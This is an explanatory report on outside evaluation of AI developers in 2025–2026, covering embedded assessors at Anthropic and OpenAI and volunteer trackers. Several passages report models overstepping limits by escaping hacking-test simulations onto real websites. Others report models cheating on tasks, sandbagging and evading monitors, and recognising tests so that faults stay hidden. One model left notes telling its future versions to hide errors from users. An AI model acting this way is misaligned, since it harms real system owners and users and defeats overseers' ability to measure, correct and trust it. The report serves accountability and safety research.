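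Evaluators can also cause accidents. To measure how well a model can hack, testers remove the safeguards that would make it refuse and let it attack a simulated network. In July 2026, several models got out of such simulations and onto real systems.

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and others, had told the models that they had no internet connection when they did. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. The UK AI Security Institute had connected its simulation to the internet on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told the agents exactly what they could do online. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The test began on July 25. The institute noticed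 the activity on July 28 from unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour.

Irregular paused its evaluations and the institute stopped the related ones. Anthropic, whose models had also reached real systems, paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It paused its own tests only briefly, so for part of August it could probably test its models' hacking ability while outsiders could not. The outside tests had resumed by August 31, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

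The interruption was short, but the conditions that ended it are permanent and add work to every test. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), organizations that test its unreleased models with weakened safeguards against hacking should, by default, work in a sealed environment without internet access and check the seal before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, make sure each challenge has a solution, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and monitor it in real time. Most of these requirements are sensible. Anthropic has found, for example, that agents tend to look for other routes, including forbidden ones, when a challenge is impossible.

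Sealing a test off from the internet also makes it less realistic. The institute had given its simulation internet access because real attackers have it. A sealed test is safer but may underestimate what a model could do outside it. Anthropic allows exceptions, which it will work out with evaluators case by case, so the developer has a say in how realistic a third-party test can be.

### Reading test records with AI

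A single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did and, where the developer shares it, how it reasoned. A small team can't read them all in a few days. When METR reviewed GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it used AI to do much of the reading. The AI reviewers searched the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, which would have made METR's measurements too low. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, they found many cases of cheating on tasks but little sign of deliberate underperformance, which METR judged unlikely.

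The gain can be large. Suppose that an evaluation produces 5,000 transcripts, three of which contain a serious problem. Five people who each read 24 transcripts a day for four days get through 480, or 9.6 percent. Even if they never miss anything, their chance of finding at least one of the three is

1 − (1 − 0.096)³ ≈ 26 percent

An AI reader that goes through all 5,000 but overlooks a problem 30 percent of the time does much better, provided that its mistakes are independent:

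1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 percent

The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. If the model describes its misbehavior in a way that fools the reader once, it may well fool the reader all three times.

METR has tested how far such readers can be trusted. In its 2025 experiments, models tried to solve one difficult problem while persuading an automated monitor that they were working on another. When the problem required reasoning, monitors that could see the reasoning caught the models reliably, largely because the models nearly always wrote down their plan for evading the monitor. But a small model trained directly against a much larger monitor learned to fool it. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether training has taught a model to make its reasoning look innocent, and it cannot learn this from the reasoning itself. For GPT-5, METR put such questions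 to OpenAI in an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased its confidence in the results. The AI reader saved labor, but trust in it still rested partly on OpenAI's statements.

People also have to judge what the reader flags. Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. A hurried evaluator could easily make the same mistake.

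### Models that recognize tests

By early 2026 METR considered it typical for AI systems to know when they were being tested, and found that they behave better when they know. This matters less for tests of ability, where a model usually gains nothing by failing, than for tests of whether it would lie, cheat or exceed its instructions. In June METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning at length about its test environment. METR warned that further training might simply make models better at evading monitoring, and that a pre-release test could not rule this out because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

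A test can miss a fault if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 80 percent of the runs it does not recognize as tests. If it recognizes three-quarters of the runs and behaves well in those, the evaluator sees the fault in only 20 percent of all runs. If recognition is a matter of chance on each run, ten runs would expose the fault with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. But recognition probably depends on how the test looks, in which case a model that spots the test once will spot it every time, and repeating the test will not help. The containment rules that followed the July incidents may give models more clues, because real work seldom comes with a sealed network and a list of forbidden targets.

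OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and should be read alongside the evidence that the model recognizes tests.

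OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade detection, so these results do not mean that the model was hiding something. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of any goal beyond the task at hand. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam was more pessimistic, warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. His warning is compatible with Mallen's view because it concerns whether anyone will be able to tell what goals later models have.

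METR is exploring several ways to address models' ability to recognize tests. It could build simulations realistic enough to pass for ordinary work, though it is unsure whether that is feasible. It could look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, which requires more than black-box access. Companies could also track and investigate misbehavior in real use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested. Most of this work requires evaluators to have access to the developer's own systems and records, which donations cannot guarantee.

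## Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access to internal systems and records, which donations cannot guarantee. The evaluators would work inside the companies as assessors and see roughly what an employee sees. Within about two months, Anthropic had hired a consulting firm to do this and OpenAI had signed agreements with four smaller organizations.

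### The pledges of September 2026

Assessors inside a company can look for problems earlier than those who test a model just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Assessors inside a company can also check things that a test of the model leaves out, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where AI agents run.

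Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on September 12 that urged AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access." Neither gave detailed terms. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, pointed out that the company had named no partner and set no conditions of access.

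According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on September 18 asking for assessors who are "meaningfully independent." Their minimum conditions are that no leading AI company owns or governs an assessor or has other significant business with it, and that no payment depends on what the assessor finds.

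The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is less than Altman had promised, because an assessor can test a control, such as software that monitors AI agents for misbehavior, without reading staff messages or following the decision to release a model. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the omission as a further sign that the company was retreating to the weaker promise.

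The day after the accord, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the idea could fail if assessors got too little access or too few resources, or if their results carried little weight in companies' decisions.

### Accenture's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the embedded evaluation. Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Its staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and speak directly to the people involved. They can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

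That is a wider remit than any of OpenAI's four assessors received. But Anthropic was still working out many of the details, and it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what assessors should see or how they should report it. Reporting matters at least as much as access, because if Faculty's staff saw everything but could publish only what Anthropic approved, the public would learn little more than before.

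Anthropic pays Accenture directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent and there is no settled way to fund it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic favors pooled or government funding but plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements until that exists, and it was discussing a pilot that METR itself would fund.

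Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Together that is at least $400 million a year, far more than nonprofit assessors have and about 17 times the $24 million a year that METR's recent commitments would provide over three years. Not all of it will go toward checking Anthropic, because Accenture intends to work for other developers too.

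By the standards of the researchers' letter, Accenture's weak point is that it also sells services built on Claude, so it gains when its customers trust the model it is assessing. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and neither company has described any payment that depends on results. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience selling these services as an advantage, since Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice.

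The usual test of an auditor's independence, the share of its fees that comes from one client, would miss the problem. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only 0.3 percent, making Accenture look much less dependent than a small nonprofit. But Faculty is far smaller than its parent, and one large contract could make up much of its work. Other parts of Accenture may have more at stake than Faculty does. To use invented figures, suppose the assessment contract is worth $50 million a year and Accenture's Claude services bring in $500 million. A critical report that cost Accenture a tenth of those sales would cost it as much revenue as losing the contract. An assessor's total business with the auditee therefore matters more than its audit fee.

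A second assessor could limit the damage by checking the first one's work, particularly if Anthropic doesn't pay it. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic has said it will add other assessors. Even then, the dispute over independence would continue. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

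### A trial run at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a small version of the same idea before Altman's pledge. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

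METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future.

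The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also that summer, had a different weakness. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they had AI agents do a large part of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

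### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email.

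OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three employees had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also describes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations.

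Those recommendations appear in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to keep its promise of employee-like access and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They explained that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies while it was under way. They said that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood, that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that Wang had repeatedly asked for her access to the executive's inbox to end and reported within minutes that she had opened the sensitive email.

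Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages, which are confidential. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could reduce what assessors learn. Assessors rely on employees to mention what the documents leave out, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will say less. The letter described former colleagues as already afraid to speak.

Balesni's career also shows how small this field is. He was a founding member of Apollo Research, which soon afterward became one of OpenAI's assessors. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Such moves help each side understand the other, but they can also lead to capture.

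### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organizations that study how AI models behave or work internally.

| Assessor | Question | Extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
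| METR | How do models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | One training run | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment tests good enough? | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Findings, after redaction, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
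| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | Researchers working within OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Lessons as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's engagement is the largest whose size is known. Its six people working for four months will put in about 500 days of work, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also supplies the tools and computing power that Apollo and Transluce need for their tests.

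METR's task is narrower than the one it proposed in October, a broad survey of how a developer's AI agents might misbehave, ideally conducted with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive." Within the single training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider study of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

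Transluce, by contrast, has a useful subject but little time. If OpenAI's alignment tests have gaps, every safety claim that relies on them is weaker than it looks. Six weeks may be enough to find some gaps. OpenAI and Transluce intend to add about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would get wider access and information on how test results affect release decisions. Until then, Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often OpenAI's most capable.

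Goodfire's engagement is hard to call an audit. Its researchers will use their own software to look inside models, find the causes of unwanted behavior and help correct them. Their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that the auditee has tried to buy would have difficulty meeting the conditions in the researchers' letter.

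The engagements are pilots, and OpenAI alone decides whether they continue, so each assessor needs its goodwill to get a second one. OpenAI says it expects further placements and wants to work with several assessors over the long term. ITPro attributes the agreements to political pressure, which could ease. They came in the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its AI agents.

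### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo has made more of its terms public than the others have. Its job is to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI had already seen something of the kind. While it was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that told its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will examine four claims:

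1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo will report on the first claim separately and cover the other three in a second report.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Before publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

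Information from conversations with employees is more tightly controlled. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training. If Apollo finds this gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap, subject to the rules on confidential information. If the records are outside its agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot reveal what the engineer said.

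Such a rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be wrong and a company should not have to answer in public for every remark one of them makes. But the rule lets the auditee decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. The public also learns little from a refusal, because readers can't tell whether the company is hiding a serious fault or protecting a trade secret.

Even so, Apollo's right to explain what it could not do improves on the summer trial, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement. They make it harder for OpenAI to present an inconclusive assessment as a clean one.

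Apollo also cannot talk freely to employees who are not on the approved list. If one of them approaches an assessor, the assessor has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem therefore knows that OpenAI will be told before they can discuss it. A few weeks earlier, the company dismissed two people who say their contact with evaluators was the reason.

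The effect on what assessors hear could be large. Suppose 30 employees know about a fault, and each has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it to an assessor who is free to talk to anyone. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

If only four of the 30 employees are on the approved list and nobody else comes forward, the chance that at least one speaks up drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If fear also halves each person's chance of speaking up, it drops to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores how employees influence one another, but the number of people an assessor can talk to matters a great deal when each is unlikely to speak up.

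### Is it employee-level access?

Most critics agree that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's phrase. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

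Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection, that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers such checks an assessor's main job. Anthropic's description of embedded evaluation includes them, though it is not yet clear how well Faculty will do them. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots, since the partners are credible and, in his view, nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

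OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can seek an official statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

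The companies fear that assessors could carry trade secrets to rivals, and the thefts and attacks at METR that spring showed that a small evaluator can be an easier target than the developer it works with. These risks justify company laptops, escorts and limits on copying. They are a weaker reason for the companies to choose which employees an assessor may speak to, because a conversation in the building under a confidentiality agreement exposes little that the assessor has not already seen. Protecting staff from having casual remarks quoted is a better reason for that rule, but the attestation requirement already protects them from this.

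Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted much less. Without legal backing, an assessor that insists on full access may get none. California's proposals to require access by law are partly a response to this weakness.

Although Apollo had accepted the pilot, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote publicly in early December that OpenAI was not giving the access it had committed to, because OpenAI now interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that outside experts said this would prevent Apollo from judging credibly whether OpenAI's systems pursue the goals their creators intended.

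If Meinke is right, the limit would weaken Apollo's second report most. Records of one stage of training can show whether that stage rewarded subversion, but not whether models attempted it in the months when OpenAI's staff were using them for everyday work. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since Chen was describing the initial access and Meinke the limits that seemed likely. Neither has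 named a specific request that OpenAI refused. A captured assessor would be unlikely to criticize its host in the middle of a negotiation, though the criticism may make OpenAI more careful about whom it invites next.

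## Volunteer trackers of AI companies

Assessors such as Apollo can examine only what a developer lets them, but other outsiders work without an agreement. They read what AI companies publish, collect reports of harm and compare companies' conduct with their promises. AI Lab Watch was one person's scorecard of the leading developers. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, tracked the safety promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The AI Incident Database catalogs harm from AI systems in use. A Stanford-led group of academics publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index.

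| Tracker | Who does the work | Who pays | Updates | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, nearly alone | Nobody at launch | Last posts on companies in August 2025 | Stopped |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project, with many volunteers | Public donations | February 2025 | Apparently a one-time check; the group is active |
| AI Incident Database | Small staff, editors and members of the public | Project grants; sponsors on trial | Continuous | Running, but short of steady funding |
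| Transparency Index | University researchers | Presumably their universities | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | Running, with a longer gap |
| AI Safety Index | Institute staff and a review panel | The institute | About every six months since December 2024 | Running |

### AI Lab Watch and the missing evaluators

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. The website listed what AI companies should do for safety and scored them on whether they did it. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he called the project "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me," although Michael Keenan had built most of the site.

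Four weeks later Stein-Perlman published *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024). He went through the companies' public statements and found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, though many people in AI safety believed it routinely tested models before release. He knew of only one recent case of early access, in which Google DeepMind shared Gemini models with the UK's institute but kept their safety training in place and did not let the testers fine-tune them. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that independent audits before a release were important and that it would say more that year. As far as he could tell, it never did, apart from mentioning METR's test of GPT-4.

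The companies could reply that they used outside "red-teamers," people who try to provoke bad behavior from a model. Stein-Perlman explained that this was a weaker check because a red-teamer is typically a specialist, such as a biologist, who spends about 10 hours with the model, whereas an evaluator brings standardized tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. Red-teamers may also test the model with its safeguards on. If a biologist then fails to get dangerous instructions, someone skilled at getting around safeguards might still succeed.

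The evidence was public, and METR itself described its early work as informal pilots. But evaluators who hoped for access to the next model had little reason to publish a comparison of the companies' records. Stein-Perlman had no such access to lose. He did leave out the outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mistake an insider might have avoided, until a reader, Mary Phuong, pointed them out. He also couldn't settle whether companies had promised the UK institute early access, as Politico had reported. He suspected they had not, but the companies had not clarified.

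Outside testing has grown much since then, though nobody knows how much the post contributed. METR has examined internal models at four companies, and evaluators sometimes get versions with weakened safeguards, as Stein-Perlman had recommended. OpenAI, for which the post had recorded "currently nothing," now leads the risk assessment category in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), partly because of its varied outside testing, though its grade there is only a C+. When Representative Greg Casar asked about the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI cited outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research in its defense. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released its logs.

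External reviewers' access to AI models has improved more than their independence or the time they get for testing. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition described external reviews as "far from independent," and SecureBio got only four business days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

### Why AI Lab Watch stopped

Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. He also started a second site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, which he described in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* as "approximately the only analysis" of its kind. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he explained that Meta had concluded its models were far from dangerous at hacking after testing them without letting them reason step by step or use tools. Meta later acknowledged this limitation but kept the same method.

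The last posts about companies on Stein-Perlman's list date from August 2025, and he now researches where donors should give money. Lack of funding does not explain the change. Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* put the project's needs in the lowest category, under about $250,000, and reported that Stein-Perlman was not accepting donations because he was unsure the project was the best thing for him to work on. He did not give burnout as the reason, though it is an obvious danger for someone doing such work alone.

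A tracker with one maintainer ends when that person leaves. Suppose each maintainer has a 30 percent chance of leaving each year. A tracker with one maintainer then has a 34 percent chance of lasting three years (0.7³). If any one of three people could keep it going, the chance rises to about 72 percent (1 − (1 − 0.343)³). The 30 percent rate is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that people leave for unrelated reasons, which is not the case when a shared grant runs out.

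When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, he looked for an institution to host it. He also expected that a project better at winning public attention would soon appear, with a credible organization behind it, recognized experts as graders and a set process. The first AI Safety Index, which came out about seven months later, fits that description. But the Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which leaves less room for the close reading of test reports that AI Lab Watch did.

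By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even a level 1 audit of one company would cost more than AI Lab Watch needed in total before it lapsed. Audits and volunteer tracking don't substitute for each other, since an auditor can check facts that a volunteer has to take from a company's website. But Stein-Perlman could publish the same day, without risking the loss of a client or needing a company lawyer to approve the text.

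### The Seoul promises and the subpoena

At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), sixteen companies promised that before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, they would each publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded in early 2024, compared what each company published with five parts of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled at least one part.

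That test is strict, because a company that meets four of its five parts still falls short. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published, including those of Meta and xAI. A reader who only counted documents would have given both companies credit without noticing what their frameworks lacked.

The Midas Project's tracker seems to have remained a snapshot, since the group's home page still describes it in terms of the 2025 deadline. The group has since concentrated on individual investigations, many of them about OpenAI. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra measures that the company's safety plan required. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute was over whether the plan clearly stated when those measures applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was clear, and the Midas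 Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

Volunteers are well placed to accuse a large developer of departing from its own plan, because SB 53 obliges it to publish the plan and anyone can compare that with what it releases. But the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the autonomy that would trigger the plan's measures. Settling whether it did requires tests and internal records that volunteers do not have.

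Tracking a company this closely can lead to legal demands. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston and his organization. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes Johnston as saying that OpenAI demanded every text, email and document relating to its governance and investors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon linked a similar subpoena, served on Encode, to the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and said OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him.

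The explanation is plausible, since lawyers do look for hidden backers. But Johnston told Futurism that OpenAI also wanted to know which former employees his group had spoken to and what they had discussed. Even if a court narrowed such a request, it would take up much of a small group's time, and former employees who fear being named have reason to stay silent.

### Keeping up with incidents

Of the volunteer trackers, the AI Incident Database has gone furthest toward becoming a formal organization. It opened to the public in November 2020, modeled on databases of aviation accidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), the nonprofit behind it, announced a fivefold increase in funding in March 2022. It hired its first seven staff, some part-time, and made a longtime volunteer its executive director, according to the AI Incident Database's *RAIC Holds First All Hands Meeting*. Anyone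 can submit a report, and editors decide how to record it.

The workload has grown quickly. The database held more than 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), and more than 1,200 by November 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). It added about 32 incidents a month between those dates, up from an average of 16 a month between its launch and September 2024. The rise may reflect more harm, more press coverage or faster editing, and the totals don't show which. The database also misses unreported harm, including internal incidents that companies don't disclose.

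The AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID* reports over 400,000 active users in 2025 and asks for "sustaining funding in addition to project funding." Editing the database is ongoing, routine work, which project grants suit badly. The maintainers are therefore trying a year of sponsorship by a limited number of AI safety and compliance organizations, led by the company Trustible. Sponsors get early access to the data and a say in how the database develops. They are not the developers whose systems appear in it, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but firms that sell protection against AI risk may have their own preferences about what counts as an incident.

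### Scores that depend on disclosure

The Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | All 14 companies submitted reports |
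| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 7 companies submitted reports; the researchers prepared the other 6 |

Transparency scores rose when every company took part and fell when only about half did. In 2025, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to prepare the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI themselves.

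The average scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points, but xAI and Midjourney only 14 each. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would still have been only about 45, since (13 × 40 − 28) / 11 ≈ 45. Companies were most secretive about training data and training compute, so the index cannot supply the information that Epoch AI tries to estimate.

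A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, not that its disclosures are true or that its model is safe. The index also goes out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition scored OpenAI's o3, although GPT-5 had come out four months earlier.

The researchers don't work for the companies as clients, but they can still take jobs there. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 edition, joined Google in October 2025. The team was more open about this than most paid auditors are about such moves, disclosing that it had already finalized all the scores and that another member independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

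The AI Safety Index has kept the most regular schedule of the scorecards. It covered six companies in December 2024 and nine in July 2026. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts based the latest grades on public documents and a survey. Five companies answered the survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

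Companies can stop answering surveys at any time. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered the previous survey, and that Meta was the only American company that had not. Meta has since answered, and xAI has stopped. Over the same period, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. The panel had other reasons for both grade changes, but it is hard to tell whether a company has become less safe or has only stopped answering.

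The Future of Life Institute has no clients to please, but it does campaign for a cause. Two of its ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organized. Counting survey answers is reasonable because they give the public information it would not otherwise have. The endorsement indicator, however, measures agreement with a campaign more than it measures safety.

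Disclosure also exposes a company to criticism. Stein-Perlman could find the flaw in Meta's hacking tests only because Meta had published them. A scorecard corrects for this by giving lower scores to companies that don't disclose, but a low score does little harm to a company whose customers don't care. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

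### Safe harbors for outside testers

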